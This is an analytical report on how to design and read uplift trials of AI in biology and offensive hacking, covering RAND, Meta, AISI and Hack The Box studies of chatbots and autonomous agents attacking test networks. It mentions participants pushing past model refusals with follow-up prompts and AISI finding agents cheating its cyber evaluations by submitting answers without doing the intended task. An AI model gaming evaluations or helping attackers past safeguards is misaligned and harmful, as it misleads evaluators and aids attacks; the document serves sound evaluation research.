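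The second part of the prediction, that more people would finish, can be tested only in the laboratory. The cloning rate with 2026 models would have to be clearly higher than the rate without AI. If the true rates were 32 and 18 per cent, a trial would need roughly 150 people per arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a rise in completion of the core sequence from 6.6 to 10 per cent, it would need more than 800 per arm. A new trial of the original size could therefore miss a real improvement in the main outcome, and its designers would do better to specify the cloning step as an outcome in advance.

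They should also record how many people with a workable plan succeed at the bench. If the share stays near 41 per cent as more people get that far, planning mistakes in 2025 stopped people who could have done the practical work. If it falls sharply, those who chose correctly in 2025 were probably the more capable participants, and a lack of bench skill would stop most of the others even with perfect advice.

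## Trials of hacking tasks, with and without AI

Trials of hacking tasks avoid several problems that make biology trials slow and hard to interpret. The usual task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Researchers score the task by checking whether the string is correct, so they don't have to judge the quality of a plan. Participants work entirely on a computer, so researchers can record every command and time each step.

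The stand-in task can also be much closer to a real attack. Participants can use the same tools as criminals, because the target is an isolated machine built to be attacked. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes as hardened and without a planted route for the attacker. The institute used it to test AI models working alone, but people could attempt the same network. Biologists have no safe equivalent, because practising on a dangerous virus puts people at risk.

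Most hacking trials use a simpler setup than Zero Energy. Someone has planted the weakness, so participants know that a way in exists, and nobody is defending the system. RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests should now include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Without them, a trial may overstate how often a beginner would succeed against a well-run company.

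### Meta's study of Llama 3

Meta ran an early study of this kind on Llama 3 405B, the largest model in a family it released in 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study had 62 participants, all Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, the work of attacking systems to test them. The researchers called the other 31 novices, but these participants had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux terminal.

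Each participant spent an hour attacking one machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3. The researchers supplied the model without safeguards, through a chat window not connected to the machines. Participants copied text between the two and received no advice on how to use the model. The researchers divided each attack into four phases, which were surveying the target, finding a weakness, getting in and reaching the goal of full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their claims using the record of their commands.

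Novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases in the first hour and 39 of 124 in the second, a rise of 22 per cent. They were also about nine minutes faster on the phases they completed in both hours. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model and were less than two minutes faster per phase. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant. If the model had no effect, a difference at least as large would occur by chance about 34 per cent of the time for novices and 75 per cent for experts. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

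Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because everyone worked without the model first. By the second hour, participants had practised on one machine and become familiar with the tools. They may also have been tired, or short of time if the session ran into their next meeting. The rise of seven phases therefore combines the effect of the model with that of everything else that changed between the hours. If the only other effect was a gain of five phases from practice, the model added two, but if it was a loss of five from tiredness, the model added twelve. The study cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody worked through both hours without the model.

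Wan and colleagues randomised which machine each person attacked first. This prevents a difference in difficulty between the machines from being mistaken for an effect of the model, but it does not control for practice. A second group with no model in either hour would have shown how much people improve without it.

Alternatively, half of the participants could have used the model in the first hour and worked without it in the second, as in the crossover design proposed for trials with biologists. Suppose the model adds A phases and being in the second hour adds S. From the first hour to the second, people who get the model second change by S + A, and people who get it first change by S − A. Half the difference between these changes is A.

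That calculation assumes that using an AI in the first hour doesn't affect the second. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of 58 people doing defensive work such as spotting fraudulent emails, found a learning effect when participants switched from working with a language model to working alone. A similar effect in hacking would make a crossover trial understate the uplift.

Meta reported in its summary that the uplift for both groups was negligible, but accepted in the appendix that the data do not support a sound conclusion about whether the differences came from the model, chance or bias. The appendix is more reliable because the two machines were among the easiest on the training platform Hack The Box, and the researchers acknowledge that the study could have detected only large effects.

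After the session, 22 of the 31 novices said the model had helped them learn faster or more efficiently. But participants' ratings of the model had almost no relation to how much time they had saved, with correlations below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer that relied on a survey of its users would have formed a much more favourable view of the model than the completed phases justified.

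### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

In a trial commissioned by the UK government, RAND gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 and let half of them use AI. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours, and those with AI used it as a chatbot, so they had to carry out the attacks themselves.

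The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were leading models when the trial was designed or shortly before. Like the Active Site laboratory trial, this trial measured the effect of access to the models as a group.

RAND sorted participants into tiers by skill, from novices to technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. It then measured how many people in each tier completed three end-to-end attack chains. An attack chain is a series of steps in which each one makes the next one possible, and an end-to-end chain runs from the beginning to the attacker's final goal.

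In every tier, most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

The 18-point gain is stronger or weaker evidence depending on how many novices took part and how many finished without AI. If, for example, each arm had 40 novices and 20 per cent of the control arm finished, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an 18-point gain would run from about −1.5 to +37.5 points. AI might have made no difference or nearly tripled the completion rate. Such a trial would have less than an even chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 96 novices per arm.

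The comparison between the tiers is weaker still, because it depends on two uncertain estimates instead of one. If 40 per cent of technical participants finished without AI, reliably detecting a 13-point difference between the two gains would take about 410 people in each of the four groups, more than ten times as many as RAND recruited. RAND accordingly says it has limited evidence that novices gain more.

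When almost everyone fails in both arms, as on the harder chains, the risk ratio is nearly useless, but the low success rate with AI still limits how many people the AI can have helped. If two of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, for example, the true success rate would very probably be below 9 per cent, and AI could not have raised it by more than that. The chatbots of 2025 therefore did not make these attacks feasible for most people in a working day. The result is much weaker evidence about determined attackers with months to spend, and it doesn't carry over to AI systems that act on their own, which later completed the same challenges.

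Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant. RAND assigned people to arms at random, but this comparison includes only those who finished, and AI may change who finishes, so the groups may differ in other ways. If AI enables weaker participants to finish, and they take longer, the average time with AI goes up and the figure of 2.2 understates how much faster a given person would be. A better measure would include everyone and count how many had finished after each hour.

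### Help with getting started and help with carrying out the attack

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and contrasts it with "execution" uplift, which would apply to every step. RAND thinks AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, but did not make them better at the whole attack.

The two kinds of help can produce the same final result. The table shows an invented three-step chain that 10 per cent of novices finish without AI. The percentage for each later step is based only on the people who reached it.

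| | Without AI | AI helps with getting started | AI helps equally with every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first step | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Pass the second step | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Pass the third step | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Complete the chain | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The risk ratio for completing the chain is 2.0 in both cases, so a trial that reports only completed chains cannot distinguish them. But 80 of every 100 novices pass the first step when AI helps people get started, compared with 50 when it helps equally throughout.

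Onboarding help increases the number of people who can begin an attack, but most of them get stuck at a later step. If that step is nearly impossible for them, the number of completed attacks hardly changes, which would explain why novices in the trial gained at the start but almost nobody finished the harder chains. Those who stay interested may still learn the later steps elsewhere, or wait for a better model. Execution help makes each attacker more likely to succeed, including those who already know how to begin.

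RAND therefore recommends that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, that companies prepare for attackers who persist longer than they used to, and that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Even a large gain on an easy first step may add few successful attacks.

Selection between steps in a chain of tasks weakens the evidence for the distinction. If AI helps more people past the first step, the extra people who reach the second are probably less able than those who would have got there alone, and would pass it less often without help. Equal pass rates at the second step could therefore hide some execution uplift, because AI may be helping the weaker people keep up. Researchers could check by starting everyone at the second step, with the answer to the first already supplied. This is easy in a hacking exercise,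 but in a biology trial someone would have to prepare each participant's materials to the same standard.

It also matters whether the gain came from skill or from motivation. A volunteer who feels lost after an hour may give up, and a chatbot that suggests something to try may keep them going. An AI that mainly sustains motivation could help a bored teenager with no particular plan a great deal, but it would be less help to a criminal who expects a large payment and so already has a reason to continue. RAND treats basic skills and motivation together. To find out which one produced the early gain, a trial would have to vary them separately, for instance by paying some participants much more for finishing.

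### What the refusals mean for the result

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. About 16 of them, or 40 per cent, needed three or more follow-ups. RAND reports that this made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measures the effect of a product with its safeguards, used by people with a certain amount of skill and patience in getting round them, rather than the most that the underlying model could contribute. The same was true of RAND's trial on planning biological attacks. But refusals could not have held anyone back in Meta's study, because the model had no safeguards.

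Whether this is a flaw depends on the threat model. A beginner with an ordinary chatbot subscription would face refusals too, so a trial that removed them would overstate the help available. Other attackers may download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and for them the trial probably understates the uplift. A company also can't tell from the trial how much its model's safety depends on refusals, which it would need to know before relaxing them.

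Leaving out the people who met refusals would have made the AI arm no longer comparable with the control arm. A third arm using the same models with safeguards off would show what the models could add, when compared with the control arm, and how much the safeguards reduced uplift, when compared with the other AI arm. But splitting the 157 participants three ways would make the groups smaller, and they were already too small to detect a substantial gain. Refusal behaviour also changes as companies update their products, so an estimate that includes safeguards may go out of date even if the model stays the same.

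### A randomised study of reverse engineering

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied a single skill, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders use it to analyse malicious software, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses. The researchers recruited 24 novices and 24 experts from people who had answered a survey about using language models for this work. Even the novices were therefore familiar with the subject and the tools, and they resemble security students more than members of the public.

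Each person attempted two challenges and had AI for one of them, chosen at random. The researchers made the challenges very different so that finishing one would help little with the other. Participants used a professional program for analysing software, with the AI built in, and could ask the AI, for example, to summarise a piece of code or look for a vulnerability. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the review *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025).

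With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98 per cent, to the level of the experts, who gained little. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a later paper that reuses the data, explains that this rate is a participant's score divided by the time taken. Understanding a program equally well in half the time would therefore count as a gain of 100 per cent. The result doesn't mean that twice as many novices succeeded, and it matters less for an attacker who has plenty of time.

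The AI also sometimes left experts worse off by inventing problems, mainly when they asked it to find vulnerabilities, the task closest to an attack. It helped most with recognising standard algorithms, which people identified up to 2.4 times faster. Basque and colleagues conclude that the models of the time worked best as a quick filter for someone who could judge their output.

All three studies found a larger gain among the less skilled participants.

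| Study | Measure | Change with AI, novices | Change with AI, more skilled participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Phases completed in an hour | +22% | −6% |
| RAND | Completion of the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
| Basque and colleagues | Understanding per unit of time | about +98% | little change |

The measures differ too much to average. Meta's result may also reflect practice, and RAND's may be chance, but because the two results agree, it is more likely that chatbots helped novices more than experts on tasks of this difficulty. On harder tasks, experts might gain more than novices, because AI could help experts who were already close to finishing, while novices might fail even with AI. RAND's results on its harder chains don't show whether this happens, because almost everyone failed them.

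### What hacking contests add

Contests attract far more people than trials, but the organisers do not decide who uses AI. Hack The Box compared 120 teams of AI agents working under human supervision with 958 human-only teams over 72 hours. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the human-only teams. The AI teams had a 3.2-fold advantage in solve rate overall and a 1.69-fold advantage among the top 5 per cent of teams.

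The narrowing advantage fits the results of the trials, but the teams chose whether to use AI, and better-prepared teams may have been more likely to use it. Hack The Box has acknowledged that its later contest data have the same problem, saying that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better" (quoted in ITPro, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, 2026).

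Some smaller studies have no randomised control arm. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), all 41 participants had an AI assistant. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one of its own researchers, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who solved four of five challenges with an AI hacking tool. The study compares this result with those of contestants in a hacking competition. The contestants may have differed from the researcher in skill as well as tools, so the comparison can't show how the researcher would have done without the AI.

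The trials lasted hours, but contest records cover years. CyLab Academy (2026) examined its competitions from 2021 to 2026 and found that the newest entrants were better prepared than any earlier group. Students who returned after AI tools became widespread improved at only about half the rate of those who had returned before. The first finding resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial. The second suggests that people who begin with AI may be slower to acquire the skills needed for harder attacks, although many other things about the students and the contests also changed over those years. If AI does slow learning, an eight-hour trial would record the early gain but not the slower progress afterward. That slower progress would matter less as AI systems became able to do the harder steps themselves.

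## The same hacking tasks given to an AI agent

Four of the researchers behind RAND's trial later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a Claude model run commands on a computer, read the output and choose what to do next. The challenges included the harder chains that almost nobody had finished. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than 20 US dollars in usage fees.

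The prompts were simple and contained no real knowledge of hacking. A person stepped in only when a process hung, so the AI worked almost alone. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were beyond novices and fairly technical people in 2025. Unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious programs written by more skilled people, but an agent can write and run one on request. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that beginners will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

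The results are good evidence that an agent can solve these challenges. The claim about novices is less well supported, because no novice took part. The researchers already knew the challenges and could probably tell a frozen process from a slow one. They also acknowledge that some non-technical users may find the program daunting to install, though a chatbot can help with that. A one-day trial with twenty novices, each with a computer, could resolve most of these doubts.

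RAND reports that the agent solved each challenge, but not how often it would succeed if it tried again. In at least one run, a model also used progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could build on a break-in that a company has not fully cleaned up. It also weakens the measurement, since the second model's time and cost don't cover the whole task. Resetting the target before each run would prevent this head start.

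The researchers think capture-the-flag challenges may be close to saturation, where leading models solve nearly all of them and scores no longer distinguish the models. They want tests with active defenders instead, but these cost more to build, and the results depend on the defenders' skill. The same model could look harmless against a strong team and dangerous against a weak one. Defenders may also use AI, so researchers would have to vary the AI available to both sides to learn which gains more.

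### Three changes at once

The follow-up used newer models and ran them inside an agent program instead of a chat window. The agent also carried out the attacks, which participants had previously done themselves. RAND did not randomise anyone in the follow-up, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from each change. The invented figures below illustrate the problem, with each row giving the share of novices who would finish a hard attack chain under a different explanation.

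| Explanation | 2025 model as chatbot | 2025 model as agent | 2026 model as chatbot | 2026 model as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent program made most of the difference | 2% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| The newer model made most of the difference | 2% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Success needed both | 2% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

RAND tested only the 2025 chatbots and the 2026 agents. Those two columns are the same in every row, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Each explanation would teach a developer something different. If the agent program made most of the difference, the ability already existed in 2025, and a trial with agents that year would have found it. If the newer model made most of the difference, a developer would need to test each new model even if people used it in the same way. If success needed both, testing either change alone would have been falsely reassuring.

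Other tests suggest that the agent program mattered. The cloud security company Wiz and the AI security laboratory Irregular ran three models as agents on ten challenges based on real vulnerabilities. Two of the three, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the chatbots in RAND's trial. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports that the agents were generally highly proficient when the task gave them clear direction. The challenges differed from RAND's, so the comparison is loose, but the models in RAND's trial may have been capable of more than participants could get from them through a chat window.

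Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* explains that the surrounding software, often called a harness, makes such a difference because it connects the model to tools, files and a record of earlier work. Without a harness, a model can answer questions but can't reliably run code or finish a long piece of work by itself. Niels Provos used a harness with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the models in RAND's follow-up, and replicated findings from more advanced models that were not generally available.

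An agent may also use far more computing than a person chatting for eight hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) normally limits the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in each run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from a higher limit. Part of an apparent improvement in models may therefore come from a larger token budget.

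A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning novices to five arms:

- the internet only
- a 2025 model as a chatbot
- the same 2025 model as an agent
- a 2026 model as a chatbot
- the same 2026 model as an agent

Comparing the two chatbot arms would show what the newer model adds for people who do the work themselves, and comparing the chatbot and agent arms for one model would show what the agent program adds. If the true success rates were 10 and 70 per cent, 15 people per arm would give nearly a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would then need 75 people, fewer than half of the 157 in RAND's original trial, but detecting smaller differences would take many more.

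The effect of the interface is harder to separate from the effect of who does the work, because an agent that runs commands is doing the work. Researchers could add an arm in which the agent proposes each command and the participant types it. If these participants succeed as often as those whose agent acts freely, the chatbot users probably failed for lack of good instructions. If they do much worse, the agent's speed and ability to try many things probably explain more of its success. Running the AI alone would show whether the novice contributes anything. Developers would have to keep the 2025 models available, and researchers would have to give every arm the same token limit.

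### Whether the agent could have known the answers

Contestants often publish solutions to hacking challenges, and a model may learn them during training. RAND does not mention a check for this in its summary of the follow-up. Leaked solutions cannot have come from its report on the original trial, which RAND published on 28 May 2026, after testing the newer models. If solutions had been online for years, the 2025 chatbots had probably been trained on them too, yet their users still failed. Leaked solutions would better explain the improvement if they appeared online between the two generations of models, or if newer models recalled such material more reliably. An agent with internet access might also look up a solution during the test.

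Results on unpublished tasks suggest that the improvement is real and not a result of leakage. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a significant rise in success on the company's private challenges, which models had almost never solved before. Irregular credits both newer models and better agent software, but the results don't show which mattered more.

RAND could check its result by giving the same agent newly written challenges of the same kind and difficulty. A sharp fall in the agent's success rate would suggest that it had remembered the old solutions. RAND could also check the record of the agent's commands, since an agent that produces a complete solution before examining the target has probably seen that solution before.

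Researchers also need those records to detect cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent can submit the correct string without having broken into the system in the way the task intended. The same score can therefore mean different things for a person and an agent, even under the same marking rule.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

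AISI has tested agents on much longer attacks, in networks that it built. One simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete attack by any model, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's follow-up, averaged 16. Both models had the same interface and token limit, so the difference is evidence that the model itself matters.

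In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37 per cent of the time. The institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardened network. The table gives the number of complete attacks in each test.

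| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
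| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes a twelfth run that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate still extends down to about 74 per cent.

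AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes through the network that its builders had not intentionally put there, so they could not have memorised a published solution. The models also worked without internet access. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost 168 dollars.

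Several features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. A setup error put the models further inside the network than AISI had planned, although they still had no passwords. AISI plans to fix the error and test models starting both outside and inside the network. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice the intrusion and respond. AISI also switched off the cyber safeguards that public users of the models would face. The protection from those safeguards may not last as similar abilities reach models that people can download and modify. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

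A success rate means something different when there are no defenders. An attacker who succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, and who can try again without consequences, has about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber security agency, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against reading the December result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Zorz reports that Haigh also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves.

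AISI measured what an agent can do in a given simulation, but not how much the models would help a human attacker. That would require a trial comparing how often people succeed with and without an agent.

### Teams with agents in a hacking contest

While RAND's participants were working with chatbots, some hackers were already supervising agents in Hack The Box's November 2025 contest, which had 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Hack The Box calls the contest a "controlled comparison" of agents and people, but the teams chose whether to use AI.

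In the published figures, 73 per cent of AI teams and 46 per cent of human-only teams solved at least one challenge, but these shares cover only teams that attempted one. Those were 120 of the 156 registered AI teams and 958 of the 1,337 human-only teams. Counting every registered team lowers the shares to about 56 and 33 per cent and raises the ratio between them from about 1.6 to about 1.7, so leaving out inactive teams had little effect on the comparison.

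The size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high but completed only up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. Among the best teams, those with AI solved 27 per cent of challenges, compared with 16 per cent for those without it, and worked about four times as fast. Lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

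That pattern seems to conflict with RAND's view that agents now let novices carry out these attacks. The contest's challenges were probably harder for the agents of the time, and a weak team may not notice when an agent has stopped making progress. Supervision would matter much less on a task that the agent can finish unaided. The two results are compatible if agents stopped needing skilled supervision on tasks like RAND's between November 2025 and April 2026, but neither study tested that directly.

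Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the result, because it runs a training platform and its president concluded that companies should train staff to direct and check AI. The contest is still useful evidence that agents under human supervision were solving difficult challenges in 2025.

### How quickly the chatbot result went out of date

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between the newest models in RAND's trial (August 2025) and the agents in the follow-up (April 2026). The newest models AISI tested that spring were ahead of the trend.

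RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the follow-up on 25 June. The tasks and scoring were the same, but the results were nearly opposite. A trial that finds no significant uplift from chatbots is therefore weak evidence about what agents will make possible a few months later.

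## Which parts of the design depend on the kind of AI tested

When RAND's researchers swapped chatbots for an agent, they kept the hacking challenges and the scoring rule, so those parts of the test didn't depend on the kind of AI. But an uplift trial also has a control arm, an interface, user training, a time limit, a safeguards setting and participants, and researchers have mostly chosen these with chatbots in mind. Whether the method fits any AI depends on how much would have to change for a different system, such as an agent or a protein-design program, which proposes new protein molecules and doesn't hold a conversation.

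In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people who had run uplift studies of language models and interviewed the 16 who agreed, only one of whom was from an AI company. They identified nine recurring problems from the interviews. Two researchers separately rated how much each problem stems from properties specific to language models, and a third settled disagreements.

| Rating | Problems |
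|---|---|
| Specific to language models | The model changes during the trial |
| Known from other trials, but the usual remedies are inadequate | Choosing a control arm; differences in skill with AI; AI reaching the control arm; participants' expectations of AI |
| Known from other trials, and the usual remedies mostly work | Realistic tasks; recruitment; publishing enough detail; applying results to other models and later dates |

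On these ratings, five of the nine problems need remedies that ordinary trials don't supply. But the interviewees had studied only language models, so they couldn't compare them with anything else. Even the one problem in the top row, that a model can change during a trial, has little to do with how a language model works. It happens because a company runs the model on its own servers and updates it. A language model that researchers download stays the same, while a protein-design program offered as an online service could change during a trial. Much of what seems to depend on the type of AI actually depends on how people get it and use it.

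### The task and its scoring

Checking whether cells are alive or whether a participant has retrieved a hidden string does not require knowing how the AI works. AI can change what a score measures, but this is less of a problem for misuse trials than for studies of learning. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a programming test that once drew on syntax, logic and debugging as separate skills. With AI, the same test may measure only whether the program gets finished. That would spoil a study of programming ability but not a misuse trial, because a finished weapon is equally dangerous whether or not its maker understood each step.

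The choice of task depends more on the kind of AI than the scoring does. A trial of a protein-design program on Active Site's five laboratory tasks would almost certainly find no uplift, because none of them required a new protein. A reader could mistake that result for evidence that the program was harmless. Researchers would instead have to find a step in the threat model where new designs might help an attacker and build a task around it. They could still score the task by counting who succeeds.

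Tasks can outlast the AI, so interviewees proposed that several organisations build shared libraries of them, so that each new system could be tested on the same ones. The tasks would need version numbers, because success rates cannot be compared if the pass mark changes even slightly. During its trial, Active Site cut the amount of virus required for a pass to a fifth of the original. The organisations would also have to restrict access, or future models might learn the solutions in training.

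### What the control arm goes without

An uplift figure always compares an AI with something else. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures its advantage over autocomplete. In a chatbot trial, "the internet without AI" is a reasonable comparison, although search engines with built-in AI answers are making it harder to provide. For a protein-design program, the right comparison is less obvious, because its users could also have a chatbot to help them run it. These invented success rates show why the choice of comparison matters.

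| | Without the design program | With the design program |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | 5% |
| Internet and a chatbot | 15% | 40% |

A trial without chatbots would find that the program adds nothing. A trial in which both arms had a chatbot would find an uplift of 25 points, which is more relevant to an attacker in 2026. Testing all four combinations of program and chatbot would show both results but would need more participants. *Principles and Guidelines* gives a rule of thumb that detecting that one tool changes the effect of another takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect of a single tool.

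When testing an agent, researchers could let the control arm use the chatbots people already have. This measures what the agent adds today, but it can hide a large change over time. Suppose six successive systems each raise the success rate by 5 points, taking it from 5 per cent to 35 per cent. If each trial used the previous system as its control, each would measure an uplift of only 5 points. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, and McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar ratchet when developers judge a model's benchmark scores only against those of other models. A second control arm without any AI would show the total rise. The interviewees also want agreed control conditions for common settings, so that trials by different teams use the same reference point.

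### When the control arm uses AI anyway

If some control participants use a chatbot at home, the trial can underestimate uplift. For example, if AI raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, and a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it with the same benefit, the control arm's rate rises to 12 per cent. The measured uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 8, and the risk ratio from 2.0 to about 1.7. For 80 per cent power, the trial would need about 325 people per arm instead of 200.

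Researchers can correct for this if they know who used AI. They divide the measured difference in success by the difference between the arms in the share of participants who used AI. Here that is 8 points divided by 0.8, which recovers the original 10. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this correction as a check and keeps the comparison of the arms as assigned as the main result. The correction assumes that assignment to an arm affects success only through AI use, and it depends on honest records of that use. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 control participants reported using AI, which would have shrunk the measured uplift by about a twentieth.

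AI can also affect the control arm indirectly, when participants share advice. Interviewees suggested scheduling the two arms at different times or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet. Researchers can also randomise whole teams or classes, but this gives less information per person because members of a group resemble one another. Keeping the arms separate is harder in longer and more realistic trials, since participants have more time to talk and to try things at home. Bonuses also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

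Contamination depends on how easily control participants can get the AI. They could seldom get a protein-design program that needed a licence or an expensive computer, just as control patients in a drug trial can seldom get the drug. A free program that ran on any laptop would be as hard to withhold from them as a chatbot.

### Interface, training and time

*Principles and Guidelines* includes a rule that both arms should have the same interface apart from the AI. The control arm would get a placeholder with the AI features turned off, so that nobody mistakes the benefit of a better screen layout for the benefit of the AI. This is feasible for a chat window but makes little sense for an agent, because an agent program without the AI is close to an empty command line. The rule is also hard to apply to a protein-design program, which may have no version without AI.

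The rule suits a study of what the model itself contributes. A study of misuse often doesn't need it, because an attacker gets the model, the program and its tools together. A trial can test that whole package if the researchers describe it exactly and don't credit the result to the model alone. The package may include more than the product on sale. McCaslin and colleagues mention a tool that would send live video from the laboratory bench to a model, and note that people use an AI more when it is easy and pleasant to use.

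Training would also have to change. Active Site gave everyone four hours of instruction in using AI, which suits a system that people address in ordinary language. One interviewee expected complete beginners to show little uplift at first and thought they might do much better after six months of learning to use AI. A protein-design program would probably require longer training, and it is hard to teach the software without teaching some biology, which would favor the treatment arm if only that arm were trained. Giving both arms the same training removes that bias, but the control arm would spend days learning a program it can't use. Researchers could instead teach the biology to both arms and count the software lessons as part of the treatment.

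Skill with AI varies between people, so researchers can measure it beforehand and randomise separately among more and less skilled participants. This keeps the arms balanced in small trials. The measure has to suit the system being tested, since experience with chatbots may be a poor guide to how well someone can run a design program. Relying on AI too much can be as damaging as relying on it too little. Some practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues had seen participants forget that they could also search the internet.

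A chatbot answers in seconds, so participants can ask it many questions in an eight-hour session. An agent may work for most of a day on one instruction, and a program that proposes molecules is of little use until someone has made and tested them. A time limit that is generous for a chatbot could therefore end the trial before another system had been able to help. Working time can also be hard to measure. Software developers in a study by METR (2026) found it hard to record the time they spent on a task, because they did other work while an agent was running. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting who finishes by a deadline, but they can no longer assume that participants spent all of that time working on the task.

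### Safeguards and participants

For chatbots, the safeguards setting mostly determines whether the model can refuse a request. A protein-design program may have no such setting. Its developer might instead control who receives a copy, and a trial that gives every participant a copy would then unintentionally bypass the main protection. An agent's safeguards may interrupt it partway through a task. Researchers would need to record where it stopped and whether the participant could continue alone, because a late interruption may leave an attacker with most of the work done.

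The kind of AI also affects who should take part. Novices suit chatbot trials because anyone can ask a question in plain language, and the worry is that this lets untrained people do what used to require training. A program that expects precise technical input is more likely to help people who already know what to ask for, so a trial with beginners might find no uplift and reveal little about the people who could use it. With an agent, the most inexperienced participants may be the most informative, because the agent needs so little from its user.

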